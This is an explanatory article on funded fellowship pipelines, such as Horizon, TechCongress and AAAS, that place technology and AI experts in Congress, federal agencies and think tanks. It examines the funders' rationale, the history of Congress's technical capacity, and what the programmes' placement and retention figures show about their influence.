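# Deliberate career pipelines into AI policy: how people are placed in government and think tanks, and what is known of their influence

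## What a career pipeline into AI policy is

A career pipeline into AI policy is an organised effort to recruit people who know or worry about artificial intelligence, train them in how government works, place them in policy jobs and keep them working in policy. In the United States, these jobs are in congressional offices, federal agencies and the think tanks that advise both. Foundations, career advisers and fellowship programmes have built several such pipelines since the late 2010s. Some of the money comes from philanthropists who fear catastrophic risk (the chance that advanced AI causes mass death, loss of human control or extinction) and some from technology companies. Conservative groups also run their own programmes. Practitioners call this kind of spending field-building, which means developing the people, institutions and careers in a new area of work.

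Career pipelines into AI policy place people mainly through fellowships. An outside-funded fellow works in a government or congressional office while an outside organization pays their salary. The office, agency or think tank where a fellow works, called the host office, supervises the fellow's work.

Lobbying is the activity most similar to a career pipeline. A lobbyist tries to persuade officials from outside government on behalf of a client, which has to disclose what it spends. Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap* cites filings showing that Anthropic and OpenAI together spent $6 million on lobbying in 2025, Google $16.5 million and Meta $26 million. A fellow works inside government, takes instructions from the member of Congress or the agency, and may well brief the member before the lobbyist meets them.

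In a career pipeline, an outside body looks for candidates, often before any vacancy exists, and often pays them too, whereas in ordinary recruitment the office with the vacancy advertises it, chooses someone and pays them. Government can also run a fellowship without an outside sponsor. The General Services Administration, for example, has had its Presidential Innovation Fellows since 2012, and it sent 17 new technologists to ten agencies in 2026, as reported in FedScoop's *GSA announces a fresh cohort of Presidential Innovation Fellows*.

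The revolving door is the movement of people between government and the industries or groups that government regulates. It can happen without anyone organising it, because people move for pay or interesting work, but a career pipeline can add to this movement. Some fellows of the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a Washington nonprofit, came straight from large AI companies. When an interviewer raised this in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023), Horizon's co-founder, Remco Zwetsloot, replied that former employees do not necessarily support their old companies and that some are quite critical of them. That may be true of the fellows' opinions, but his reply does not address where they go next.

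### Why Congress had room for outside experts

The complaint that Congress legislates on technology without enough technical help of its own is at least sixty years old. In 1963 Senator Edward Bartlett objected that committees took their expert advice from the same scientists who had conceived a programme and would spend the money if Congress approved it. Two remedies came in the early 1970s. In 1972 Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) to employ its own analysts. In 1973 the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) began lending Congress scientists from outside, starting with a group of seven.

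The Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment* gives the fullest account of the office. Congress first appropriated $2 million for it, for fiscal year 1974, and was providing $21.3 million by fiscal year 1995. In its last decade, the office was legally limited to 143 staff, and it relied heavily on contractors. It produced about 750 full assessments, background papers, memoranda and other products. Committee chairs could request a study, as could the office's board, which had six senators and six representatives, half from each party. The director could also start one after consulting the board. The reports informed debate without recommending a particular policy.

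Supporters found the work balanced and authoritative. Critics said that it was too slow to keep up with legislation, that some of it was biased and that other agencies already did the same job. The duplication argument prevailed in 1995, when a drive to shrink government led Congress to end the office's funding. The office closed on 29 September of that year, according to a notice kept by The Black Vault, an online archive of government documents. Congress never repealed the statute that created the office, so it could revive the office by funding it and re-establishing its board and outside advisory council. The House voted $6 million for that purpose in 2019, but the final act left the money out.

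Money alone hardly explains the gap. Transformer estimates that the office's last full budget was about $45 million in today's dollars, and Zach Graves of the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning think tank, estimates that a modern equivalent would cost closer to $100 million. Either sum is a tiny share of total federal spending. Since 2019, a unit of the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, has done part of the office's old work, and it has grown from 49 staff to more than 100. Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute, another think tank, calls the unit "better than nothing".

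House committees lost about a third of their staff in the year the office closed. *House of Representatives Staff Levels, 1977-2023* (Petersen, 2023) counts 1,947 committee staff in 1994 and 1,258 in 1995. The number has never recovered, and was 1,170 in 2023. These figures are approximate because they come from telephone directories, but the fall in 1995 is too large to be explained by errors in the directories. Congress had closed one of its two remedies from the 1970s and cut the committee staff who might have made up for the loss, but it continued to borrow scientists.

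### Who handles AI on Capitol Hill

By Petersen's count, a member of the House employs about 15 people on average, and only about eight of them work in Washington. Those eight must run the office and cover every subject the member votes on, so AI is only one of the subjects a staffer handles. Irwin (2026), in *Is a new job in Rep. Moran's office a sign Congress is ...*, reported in October 2026 that no staffer in any House member's personal office appeared to work on AI alone. Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican who has introduced a bill on reporting AI incidents, was about to hire what looked like the first, with the title of fellow.

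Committee staff have most of the technical knowledge. They prepare briefings for the committee's members, and each member's personal staff then interpret the briefings and adapt them to that member's priorities. Moran does not sit on the committees that have such staff and matter most for AI legislation, which gives him one reason to want his own specialist.

The majority party hires most committee staff. Under the rules of the House Appropriations Committee, for example, the chair appoints the committee's staff. When control of the House changes, the new majority chooses most of these few experts. Irwin noted that Democrats would make that choice in 2027 if they won the House, as observers expected.

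A single specialist, even a junior one, therefore stands out in an office of eight generalists, especially when the office does not have to pay the salary. The choice of office matters as much as the choice of person. In Roll Call's *Trading startups for statutes* (2026), Victoria Houed, a technologist who applied for a congressional fellowship in 2019 and worked in the office of the Speaker of the House, said that leadership posts, committee seats and seniority "matter more than whether or not you have good ideas".

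### The organisations

The AAAS fellowships are the largest of the established programmes described here, and later ones resemble them. The American Political Science Association had started a similar programme twenty years earlier, with a first class in 1953, according to its *History of the Congressional Fellowship Program*. That programme was then mainly meant to let scholars and journalists see Congress from inside and write about it, whereas the AAAS sent scientists to advise. According to AAAS's *Program History*, fellows now spend a year in Congress, the executive branch or the judiciary, about 30 scientific societies are partners, and the 2024–25 class had 281 members.

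TechCongress is a nonprofit that pays technologists to spend a year in congressional offices of both parties. Travis Moore founded it about a decade ago, after six years as an aide to a Democratic House member. He says he was increasingly swamped with technology questions in that job. He modeled TechCongress on a health policy fellowship that brings medical professionals to Capitol Hill.

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that tries to find and fund the ways of doing the most good. The news agency AFP, in an October 2026 explainer carried in The Standard, traced it to the philosopher Peter Singer's 1972 argument that distance does not weaken the duty to save a life, and to charity-evaluation and giving groups that started between 2007 and 2009. Its three main causes today are global poverty, farmed animals and global catastrophic risk, which includes AI. The movement was a main source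 of early funding for work on AI risk.

Much of that money came through Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, a foundation funded mainly by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. It was the main funder of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank at Georgetown University. Zwetsloot helped recruit staff there and saw how hard it was for technical people without policy experience to get in.

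The Horizon Institute for Public Service grew out of that experience. Open Philanthropy incubated the fellowship and gave almost $3 million for its 2022 class. Horizon then became a separate nonprofit and began raising money from other funders as well. It places people who know AI, biotechnology and other emerging technologies in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. Zwetsloot says Horizon takes no policy positions and turns away donors who want particular policy outcomes.

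A pipeline can also train people who already work in policy. The Foundation for American Innovation runs a Conservative AI Policy Fellowship for mid-career staff from Congress and the administration. They learn about AI while staying in their posts, so the programme doesn't need to place them.

### How a fellowship works, from application to exit

Horizon's programme shows the steps most clearly. Recruitment starts well before the application form, with university careers offices circulating the calls. Effective altruism's website also carried a notice of the *2026 Horizon Fellowship*. For people who are not ready for a full placement, or do not want one, Horizon runs a part-time Career Accelerator. La Follette School's *Apply by 6/21 for Horizon's AI policy Career Accelerator (virtual Sept-May)* (2026) describes the intended participants, such as a final-year undergraduate who may need funding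 for a few months of internship, or a professional who needs support through a career change lasting three to twelve months.

Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026) includes the call for the 2027 fellowship. Applicants answer written questions, sit interviews, supply references and do a short paid work test. They need technical knowledge but not policy experience. They apply for placements in the executive branch, Congress or a think tank, though the most junior can go only to think tanks.

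Training runs from January to March, part-time and online, so fellows can keep their jobs. It covers the mechanics of the federal government and practical skills such as memo writing, and ends with a weekend in Washington where the fellows meet dozens of people who already work in the field. The scientific societies provide less training. APS's *Congressional Science Fellowship* describes a fellowship in which physicists get a two-week orientation from the AAAS and then start interviewing.

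Matching follows in April and May. Fellows decide which offices to approach, and Horizon makes introductions, comments on their applications and prepares them for interviews. The offices choose whom they want, so a funder cannot place a fellow with a committee that has not agreed to take one. Horizon has its influence before that choice, when it selects the pool of fellows and decides whom to introduce to which office. Placements can be unexpected. Houed had hoped to work on consumer protection, but TechCongress's programme took her to the Speaker's office.

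Horizon pays fellows during the placement, but their work is "fully supervised and directed" by the host, according to the call. For 2027 the base salary is $78,000 for a junior fellow, $130,000 for a fellow and at least $190,000 for a senior fellow, plus stipends. Junior fellows stay six months and the others a year, with a possible second term. The sponsor stays involved, however. AAAS's *Expectations of STPF Staff*, which covers the duties of both staff and fellows, requires a fellow to negotiate and submit a written plan for the year within 45 days, send in progress reports and follow the ethics policies of both AAAS and the host. AAAS staff also try to visit each first-year fellow once at the office.

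At the end of the fellowship, the fellow finds a permanent post, moves to a second placement or leaves. Horizon's main aim is for fellows to find permanent posts. Zwetsloot told the Chronicle that he did not want to pay so much that the programme attracted people who would never accept a government salary afterwards. Some former fellows eventually reach senior positions. APS (2014) reported that Rush Holt, a physicist who had been a congressional fellow in 1982, was a congressman from New Jersey and had hosted several fellows in his own office.

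### Three questions for the evidence

The fellowship may have led to Holt's political career, but a physicist keen enough on politics to spend a year in Congress might have run for office anyway. The same doubt applies to almost every claim that a pipeline changed policy, and it helps to break such a claim into three questions.

A person came through a career pipeline only if somebody recruited, trained or paid them in order to get them into a job in AI policy. Placing people for their expertise is different from placing them for their opinions, and Horizon says it does only the first.

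Policy has changed only if a bill, a rule or a budget line differs from what it was before. A fellow can attend meetings and draft memos without policy changing.

Judging a placement's influence requires a counterfactual: what would have happened without it, including who would otherwise have held the job. The placement may have changed a good deal if the job would have stayed empty, but if a similar expert would have filled it, only the person in the job changed. Zwetsloot made a claim of this kind for a Horizon fellow who helped to run the government's free Covid test and mask programme, in a new office that "may otherwise have had trouble staffing". The "may" is appropriate because nobody observed the office without the fellow.

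Different kinds of evidence can establish different things about a pipeline. Funders' and career advisers' written plans can show what it was meant to do, but not what it achieved. Programmes' own figures show where people went and who stayed, but address what fellows would have done without the programme only through the fellows' own accounts. For example, Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, which makes a case for donating, relies on fellows' reports that the programme affected their decision to enter public service. People are poor judges of what they would otherwise have done, and gratitude to a programme probably makes their judgement worse.

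Tracing one decision through documents and testimony is the best way to see whether policy changed and whether the placed person contributed. It can show what would have happened without the fellow only if the record includes what the office planned to do before the fellow arrived. Statistical studies of staff, lobbyists and judges compare people or offices that had a certain connection or training with similar ones that did not. They can estimate what would have happened without that connection or training, on average, but they cover groups other than AI fellows.

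Interviews show what participants believe moved a decision. Survey experiments can isolate what changes an official's stated view, but that change may not affect how the official votes. Political reaction to a pipeline sometimes uncovers documents about its purpose and shows whether placements survive a change of government. It is weak evidence of influence, because a network's opponents have as much reason to exaggerate its power as its fundraisers do.

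## Why funders and career advisers chose to place people

Most of the written case for placing people in AI policy dates from 2017 to 2021 and comes from a few people who knew each other. 80,000 Hours, a career-advice nonprofit in the effective altruism movement, published a long version. *The case for building expertise to work on US AI policy* (Bowerman, 2019) urged readers to prepare for government jobs in which they could shape the long-term effects of AI. 80,000 Hours reported that the article was based on conversations with three senior officials, three federal employees who worked on science and technology, three congressional staffers and several others.

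In *Working in US AI policy* (2019, revised 2023), 80,000 Hours names Open Philanthropy as its largest funder. It also thanks Luke Muehlhauser, who worked on AI governance grants at Open Philanthropy, and Remco Zwetsloot, later of Horizon, for conversations and comments. Agreement among these people is therefore not independent evidence.

### A funder unsure which policies to want

Open Philanthropy came to field-building partly because it could not tell which AI policies were good. In *Our AI Governance Grantmaking So Far*, written while Joe Biden was president-elect, Muehlhauser wrote that the foundation wanted to reduce catastrophic risks from "transformative AI", software that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. He explained that tighter regulation in the United States and Europe might reduce those risks, or might increase them by giving an advantage to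 countries with lower safety standards. He called this problem "sign uncertainty", meaning that the funder does not know whether reaching a goal would do good or harm.

In his example of how a grantmaker works out expected value, a $1 million grant has a 60% chance of doing nothing and a 40% chance of producing 100 units of benefit. Its expected value is 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 100 = 40 units, or one unit for every $25,000. To extend his example, suppose the grant has a 30% chance of doing nothing and a 30% chance of doing 100 units of harm, with the chance of benefit still 40%. The expected value falls to 0.4 × 100 − 0.3 × 100 = 10 units, and each unit costs $100,000. A funder that compares grants by benefit per dollar will drop many goals that cost this much per unit of benefit.

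The foundation paid for research into which goals were worth having, for advice to governments, and for field-building, including scholarships and career advice. Funding people is attractive because they can act later, when somebody has a better idea of what to do.

Placing people leaves fellows to face the same uncertainty about which policies would help. A fellow who helps to draft a bill has to prefer some version of it, and may prefer one that does more harm than good. The funder is relying on the fellow's judgement instead of choosing a policy itself, so it has a strong reason to care whom the programme selects.

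Open Philanthropy opened its fellowship, the forerunner of Horizon's, in 2021. In *Technology Policy Fellowship*, its call for the following year's round, the foundation said it believed US government policy would shape the course of AI and biotechnology. It wanted people interested in its priorities to gain experience of policy work and find out whether they were suited to it.

### The argument, premise by premise

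80,000 Hours, Muehlhauser and Zwetsloot each supplied parts of a longer argument. Put together, it runs as follows.

1. Government has too few people who understand AI.
2. Chances to make important AI policy are brief and hard to predict.
3. When a chance comes, the people already in post choose among the options.
4. Staff have real discretion, because elected members cannot master every subject.
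5. Experience and contacts accumulate, so people who start early have more of both when the chance comes.
6. Placing people early therefore pays, even if most of them never change anything important.

Some evidence supports the claim that experts are scarce. In its first call for applicants, Open Philanthropy cited two figures from older programmes. TechCongress received seven placement offers for each fellow it selected in 2020, and 100 offices were interested in 30 AAAS congressional fellows in 2019. But somebody else would pay these fellows, so the figures don't show whether an office would want an AI specialist enough to pay for one itself. The number of offices that later hire their fellow with their own money would be a better test.

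The shortage may also differ from the one fellowships address. 80,000 Hours conceded that much of the demand was probably for machine-learning engineers and other technical specialists, although it thought government also wanted policy people with AI knowledge. Zwetsloot told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that, to his regret, he often found it easier to hire policy people for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology and teach them the basics of AI. If a short course can teach policy generalists enough about AI to do the job, government can fix part of the shortage by training its existing staff.

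80,000 Hours' *The US AI policy landscape*, first published in November 2025, uses the term "policy windows" for moments when action suddenly becomes possible. Congress passed the PATRIOT Act about six weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and meat safety laws four months after Upton Sinclair published *The Jungle*, his 1906 novel about the meat industry. Limits on cigarette advertising, however, came only years after a Surgeon General's report linked smoking to lung cancer, so someone who took up the subject when the report appeared had plenty of time to prepare.

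These examples were also picked with hindsight, and in all of them Congress did act. Other evidence from the same advisers suggests that chances to change policy recur. 80,000 Hours' *AI policy in the US government* notes that Congress passed major laws on the opioid epidemic in 2016 and again in 2018. (Deaths kept rising until 2022, partly because the laws dealt mainly with prescriptions while illegal fentanyl was becoming the main cause of deaths.) The 2025 guide points out that most policy changes are attached to bills that Congress must pass, such as the annual defence authorisation. A small provision on AI therefore has a new chance of passing every year.

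The premise is more convincing for a first comprehensive AI law. Even Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a Brown University computer scientist and critic of Open Philanthropy's network, shared the worry. He told Politico of a feeling in Washington that "we get one shot" before Congress stops paying attention (*How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, 2023). Counting how often Congress returns to a technology after its first major law would test the premise.

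Only officials can make official decisions, so it is almost true by definition that they choose among the options. The narrower, factual claim is that someone already working in government does better than they would by advising from outside. Several of the strategists' own success stories do not support that claim.

Muehlhauser opened his account of the grants with the Nunn-Lugar Act of 1991, which paid to secure and dismantle nuclear weapons in the former Soviet Union. The Carnegie and MacArthur foundations had funded a task force, and Ash Carter and other experts presented its report to Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar. Carter then helped draft the bill as an outsider. A footnote to Muehlhauser's article quotes Carter's later recollection that the two senators and their staff were already working on a similar plan. The credit therefore belongs partly to outside experts and partly to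 regular staff, and no placement was involved. The act does show how much technology policy can achieve, and Muehlhauser cited it only for that purpose.

Kumar Garg, a former White House official now at Renaissance Philanthropy, which advises science donors, tells a similar story in Schneider's *Doing Big Things in Policy*. Campaigners would fly to a country, buy paint in ordinary shops, test it for lead and take the results to the regulators, who had not known the paint contained lead. Garg says this alone led several countries to change the law.

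Both stories show the value of having evidence ready and getting it to the right official. A fellow in the office is well placed to do that, and so is a think tank researcher whom the office trusts, which may be why the fellowship included think tanks from the beginning. However, 80,000 Hours admits that being in the relevant part of government takes either luck or a correct forecast of which agencies and committees will gain control of AI.

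**Discretion.** 80,000 Hours argued that elected officials depend on specialists to shape their priorities and goals as well as to carry them out. Most of the mid-level and senior federal employees it interviewed could describe having had a large positive effect, and some said they had saved hundreds of millions of dollars. 80,000 Hours could not check these stories. It also reported that employees more often believed they had stopped a harmful policy than started a good one. This is plausible, but such influence is hard to measure because a policy that nobody adopted leaves little trace.

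The organisation also divided discretionary federal spending, about $1.7 trillion in 2022, by the roughly 12,000 political appointees and senior civil servants, which gives $142 million each. It called this kind of figure an upper bound, since an appointee and the manager below them cannot both control the same money. The figure has little bearing on fellows, who hold neither kind of post. The organisation warns in the same article that most of a person's work will not change the outcome, because so many people are involved in each decision. Successive drafts of a bill can help to show how much discretion a particular staffer has.

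80,000 Hours uses the term "career capital" for the knowledge, contacts and reputation that a person builds up. It says in its 2025 guide that a strong congressional staffer can move from intern to an influential policy job in two or three years. From his experience, Garg thinks a newcomer can reach the forefront of a technical subject quite quickly, but learning to raise money for an idea or get a provision into the defence bill is slow.

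Career capital can also lose its value. Congressional staff almost always have to choose a party, and serving in one administration can rule someone out of jobs in the next. If AI is moving so fast that the main decisions will come within three to five years, people also have little time to build career capital, and 80,000 Hours advises those who expect this to prefer short degrees and fellowships to long doctorates.

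Horizon has made changes that fit this urgency. Its call for applications, as posted by Binghamton University, adds a level for senior fellows, who typically have at least 12 years of experience. The call also mentions a separate AI Rapid Response Fellowship for experienced professionals who want to serve sooner. Both recruit people who already have experience instead of waiting for junior people to gain it.

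80,000 Hours thought people could get their early experience outside government. In its 2023 revision, it ranked a policy job at a leading AI company above an equally senior one in Washington, partly because moving into government later looked fairly easy.

In the same revision, 80,000 Hours estimated that the strategy needed 200 people. It wanted at least 20 people familiar with advanced AI in senior posts, and assumed that a typical entrant had about a 10% chance of reaching one. That chance may fall as more people enter, because they will compete for some of the same posts.

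80,000 Hours expects the median person on this path to have little social impact, but recommends it because the rare success could matter enormously. This reasoning is hard to refute by watching individual careers, since about 180 of the 200 people are expected never to reach a senior post. The programme would fail if the other 20 made no better decisions than the people who would otherwise have held their jobs. The case is weakest on this point, because 80,000 Hours says it does not know how much better the judgement of someone concerned about the long-term effects of AI would be than that of a typical talented official.

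The conclusion also depends on how much it is worth to reduce a small or disputed chance of catastrophe, a value judgment that no study of Washington can settle. It leaves open whether the same money would do more elsewhere, for instance in public campaigning.

### The models they copied

TechCongress copied a health programme, the Robert Wood Johnson Foundation's Health Policy Fellows. Such fellows appeal to a congressional office because a member who must vote on hospital payments can ask somebody who has worked in a hospital. TechCongress's founder, Travis Moore, told Roll Call that when he tried out the idea in 2013 and 2014, people in Washington liked it, but most people in technology doubted that anyone would give up a high salary to work in a congressional office.

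AI differs from medicine in two ways. Many hospitals and medical schools employ medical experts, but a few companies employ most of the people who have built the largest AI systems. A fellowship that wants these people has to recruit from firms that Congress may regulate. Experts also disagree about whether AI's worst risks are real, so the choice of expert can determine which problem the office hears about.

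The conservative legal movement was a much larger model. 80,000 Hours borrowed the saying "people are policy" from Ed Feulner, a founder of the conservative Heritage Foundation think tank, to explain why contacts matter. Open Philanthropy studied the movement more closely. *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth* (Muehlhauser, 2017) summarised the standard history, political scientist Steven Teles's *The Rise of the Conservative Legal Movement* (2008).

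On this account, the conservative legal movement began badly. Liberal lawyers already had a network of law professors, foundations and public-interest firms. Conservatives responded by setting up law firms organised by region and close to local businessmen, who supported government action whenever it favoured their companies, despite their free-market principles. In 1980 Michael Horowitz wrote a critical report for the Scaife Foundation, a conservative funder. He told donors to organise by issue, move most of the work close to Washington, depend less on business, compete for students and ideas in the universities, and stop funding activities that were easy to count but achieved little. By the 1990s many conservative foundations had moved their money accordingly.

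The Federalist Society, which conservative law students started in the early 1980s, became the best-known result. According to Teles, the society recruits students and lawyers, trains them through debates, makes conservative legal ideas respectable and creates a network. An AI fellowship similarly recruits, trains and connects its cohort. Separately, the legal scholar Henry Manne built up the economic study of law, with seminars for professors and judges and a fellowship that put economists through law school. Sixteen of the 33 fellows got academic jobs.

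HistPhil's *History of Philanthropy and Conservatism* (2018) describes how veterans of conservative legal groups who joined the Reagan administration argued with more traditional Republican lawyers about property rights and regulation. A more libertarian policy agenda gradually came out of those arguments. This influence from inside government is closer to the hope behind AI placements than anything the Federalist Society did on campus.

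But the conservative legal movement did much more than place people. Southworth (2025) describes a fifty-year effort in which advocacy organisations developed legal theories, found sympathetic clients, took their cases through the courts and built on each success. AI funders who expect the main decisions within a few years cannot follow that timetable. Conservative lawyers also had a fairly clear idea of what they wanted, while Open Philanthropy started from the view that it did not. Federal judges are also appointed for life, whereas congressional fellows usually have a year or two to find their next job.

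Muehlhauser also warned that the method might not work for ideas without wealthy backers. He drew this from the history of a related movement, neoliberalism, which promoted free markets and limited government. Its ideas helped large companies and wealthy people, who could afford to spread them. Coefficient Giving's *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security* gives weak commercial incentives for safety as a reason for philanthropists to fund it. If that is right, Muehlhauser's warning applies to AI safety.

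His case studies do offer some support for preparing early. In bioethics, philosophers and theologians at new institutes spent years on questions that doctors had neglected. When government commissions and courts took up those questions in the 1970s and 1980s, the bioethicists were the recognised experts, and they shaped early laws and rulings. Muehlhauser estimated that philanthropists and other early funders had spent $10–20 million, and he thought these funders had been lucky.

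He concluded that the obvious ways of building a field, such as fellowships, conferences and new centres, often work. The evidence that they work often is thin, because he picked cases partly for their resemblance to AI risk and partly because good histories existed, and few histories are written of fields that fail early. He did include two fields that stayed small, cryonics (freezing bodies in the hope of reviving them) and molecular nanotechnology. Their advocates sought popular attention before they had done much scientific work, and antagonised scientists in neighbouring fields. This is a reason to build expertise before seeking publicity, though he was unsure how much either mistake had mattered.

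### Neutral expertise and catastrophic risk

The people who designed these pipelines had two aims. One was to give government independent knowledge of AI. Zwetsloot told Politico that offices need permanent experts of their own, in large part so that corporate lobbyists do not overpower them. The other was to have more people in government who worry about what advanced AI might do. 80,000 Hours combined the two aims, hoping for people who have expertise in AI development and are also concerned about its long-term effects, though a host office might want only the expertise.

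Open Philanthropy's early recruiting shows both aims. In Open Philanthropy's *AMA*, an online question session about the new fellowship, the organisers compared it with TechCongress and the AAAS programme. They wrote that one difference was that they were "particularly excited" about applicants who, like the foundation, cared about the possible long-term effects of a few technologies, above all AI and biosecurity.

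Politico found similar wording in a document that Open Philanthropy had last updated in August 2022. The document said the fellowship would consider people who shared the foundation's interest in "global catastrophic risks" and in the long-term effects of technology. It also said the programme valued "ideological diversity" and did not expect candidates "to share any particular worldview or affiliation". By October 2023 the wording was no longer on Horizon's fellowship page.

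Zwetsloot told Politico that the fellowship was "not for the pursuit of particular policy goals". He said that Horizon did not screen applicants for belief in long-term AI risks and that its fellows held varied views about them. Open Philanthropy's spokesman, Mike Levine, said that the foundation had taken no active part in screening, training or placing fellows, even at the start, when Horizon's founders ran the programme as consultants to the foundation.

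The document and the reply can both be accurate. A programme can welcome people who share an interest in catastrophic risk without requiring that interest, and people can have it without believing that catastrophe is likely. The document also dates from when the programme still carried Open Philanthropy's name, while Zwetsloot was describing Horizon a year later. But he ran the programme in both periods, so the change of name alone does not show that selection changed. The early wording does mean that shared interests once counted in a candidate's favour.

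There is some evidence that support was not limited to people worried about transformative AI. Zwetsloot told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that fellows had worked on auditing AI tools for equity and on technology infrastructure in Africa. Muehlhauser wrote that Open Philanthropy would fund useful work by people who did not share its worries. A funder can support such people and still want more people in policy to share its worries, if it expects well-informed people to become concerned on their own. Whether they do is unknown, and can't be learned from a programme that selects people who are already concerned.

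Even if Horizon doesn't ask applicants about their beliefs, its fellows could still lean one way. Open Philanthropy announced the fellowship on the Effective Altruism Forum, where many readers already took catastrophic risk seriously. Zwetsloot says Horizon selects for ambition and commitment to public service, and fear of a catastrophe is one reason someone might leave a well-paid technical job to work in government. Comparing the views of all applicants with those of the people accepted would show whether Horizon's selection adds to a lean already present among applicants.

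## What the programmes report about placements and careers

Programmes publish much more about where their fellows went than about what their applicants believed. TechCongress' *From Fellows to Staffers* (2025) reports 130 placements in total by December 2025. The Horizon Institute for Public Service gave its most detailed count in a January job advert, *Senior Program Associate (Accelerator & Fellowship)* (2026). More than 80 fellows had taken full-time placements since 2022, and another 35, its largest class yet, were in training.

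Some other programmes report mostly on applications or on the fellows' work. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, runs fellowships of about three months in Washington. Its *DC Summer Fellowship 2026 Wrap-Up* (2026) presents 16 research projects but does not report what jobs the fellows took next, and neither does its *DC Fall Fellowship 2025 Wrap Up* (2026). The Federation of American Scientists' *Meet the Fellows Exploring Public Policy at the AI Frontier* (2026) announced a class of AI safety fellows chosen from 3,700 applicants. They develop policy proposals, for example on how to evaluate advanced models for government use.

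In Brussels, Talos Network offers experienced professionals €5,000 a month, mentoring, help with placements and online training they can do alongside a job. These details come from *AI Policy Leaders Programme*, a listing on the Effective Altruism Opportunities Board with a warning that its description is AI-generated.

| Programme | Began | Funders | Length | Number of people | Where fellows work | Careers afterwards |
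|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon | First class 2022 | Good Ventures and at least ten others | 6 or 12 months, renewable | More than 80 placed by January 2026, 35 more in training | Congress, agencies, think tanks | Over 90% of alumni moved to full-time policy or government jobs |
| TechCongress | 2015 | Several, none above 20% of the budget | 1 year | About 140 placed by early 2026 | Congressional offices and committees | Two-thirds moved to public service or nonprofits |
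| AAAS | 1973 | About 30 partner societies | 1 year | 281 in the 2024–25 class | Congress, executive branch, judiciary | — |
| GovAI in Washington | By autumn 2025 | — | About 3 months | 16 projects in summer 2026 | Supervised research at GovAI | — |
| Foundation for American Innovation (conservative fellowship) | — | — | — | — | Their existing jobs in Congress or the administration | — |
| Federation of American Scientists (AI safety) | — | — | — | 2026 class chosen from 3,700 applicants | Policy proposals | — |
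| Talos (AI Policy Leaders) | — | — | — | — | Placements in European AI policy | — |

In the reports, calls and notices used for the table, only Horizon and TechCongress give figures on participants' later careers. A retention rate would mean little for the conservative fellowship, because its participants already work for Congress or the administration.

All of the totals include people who do not work on AI. Horizon also places biotechnology experts, and AAAS fellows come from all the sciences. Khan explains in *11 Years of TechCongress Recruitment & Selections* that TechCongress used to look for people with technical degrees or experience, and has since widened its recruitment to include journalists, geneticists and economists. In 2026 it opened new tracks for climate, space, criminal justice and the digital delivery of public services.

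The table may also count some fellows twice. Impala, a database of grantmakers, lists grants from Horizon of $544,000 to the Federation of American Scientists, $240,000 to TechCongress and $150,000 to AAAS, all of which are also in the table. Impala does not give the purpose of these grants, but if any of them paid for fellows, Horizon and the recipient may both be counting the same people. Horizon also launched the AI Policy Leadership Network, which the Foundation for American Innovation co-sponsors. According to Transformer, the network offers senior policymakers dinners, expert sessions and trips to San Francisco to hear from AI companies.

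These programmes are small relative to Congress. TechCongress had hoped to place 20 fellows in 2026 but announced 15 in *Where They're Serving*. Congress has 535 voting members, so at least 97% of them got no new TechCongress fellow that year. If fellows influence legislation, they must do it from a few well-placed offices.

### Why Horizon's figures differ

Horizon's published totals range from over 50 to over 100, mainly because they come from different dates and cover different groups. Founders Pledge reported that Horizon had placed more than 50 fellows. Its assessment is undated but recommends an article from November 2023, so it was written then or later. By the summer of 2025, Horizon's call for the *2026 Horizon Fellowship* told recruits they would join more than 85 "other fellows and alumni", a number that includes people still in their placements. A year later, the call that Binghamton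 University posted put that community at more than 100.

The January 2026 job advert gives figures of 80 or more placements and 35 fellows in training, which add up to at least 115 people. Elsewhere in the advert, Horizon says the fellowship has helped more than 100 experts "fill vital roles". That figure almost certainly includes some people who were still in training.

The total can exceed 150 only if it includes people from Horizon's other programmes. The Career Accelerator had more than 60 participants in its first two rounds, but they received mentoring, training, help with applications and in some cases money. Grants can reach $100,000, but Horizon had committed only about $400,000 in all, an average of less than $7,000 per participant. Horizon also says that it has supported over 1,000 people through events, advice and headhunting, and that this led to "many dozens" of job moves. These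 moves are harder to credit to Horizon than placements it paid for, because someone who takes a careers call may already be applying for jobs.

The retention rates cover only alumni. Founders Pledge reported that 100% of the fellows who had completed the programme were still in policy or public service. In January 2026 Horizon wrote that "a large majority" stayed, and by July it said that over 90% of alumni had moved into full-time policy and government roles. These statements are consistent if everyone in the first classes stayed and a few later fellows left. If there were 80 alumni, up to seven could have left and the rate would still be over 90%.

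Horizon's claim about placement also became slightly weaker. The January advert cites a "100% placement rate", whereas the July call cites a matching rate of "nearly 100%". One fellow failing to find a host would be enough to explain the change. Neither document explains how Horizon counts people who accept a fellowship and withdraw during training, or who leave a placement halfway through the year, so both rates could exclude them.

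The category "policy and government" is also broad. Horizon's examples are government jobs at the State Department, the Department of War and a national commission on biotechnology. But a think tank job would presumably count, and the call does not rule out a policy job at an AI company. The rate therefore doesn't show how many fellows go on to work for companies that government may regulate.

### Which TechCongress fellows stay

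TechCongress describes its retention in two ways. Its founder, Travis Moore, told Roll Call that two-thirds of fellows move into public service and nonprofit organisations. In a job listing, TechCongress claimed that over two-thirds stay "in the public sector", which would normally exclude nonprofits. Victoria Houed, the former fellow in the Speaker's office, went on to the Commerce Department and then spent 2025 helping to start a nonprofit. Both moves fit Moore's description, but only the first kept her in the public sector in the usual sense.

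The number of fellows Congress itself hires is more informative. By December 2025, 35 of the 130 fellows (27%) had become full-time congressional staff. Five of them made the move that year, two into Republican offices, one into a Democratic office and two onto committee staffs. One became a policy adviser to Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, on subjects including AI, export controls and permits for data centres.

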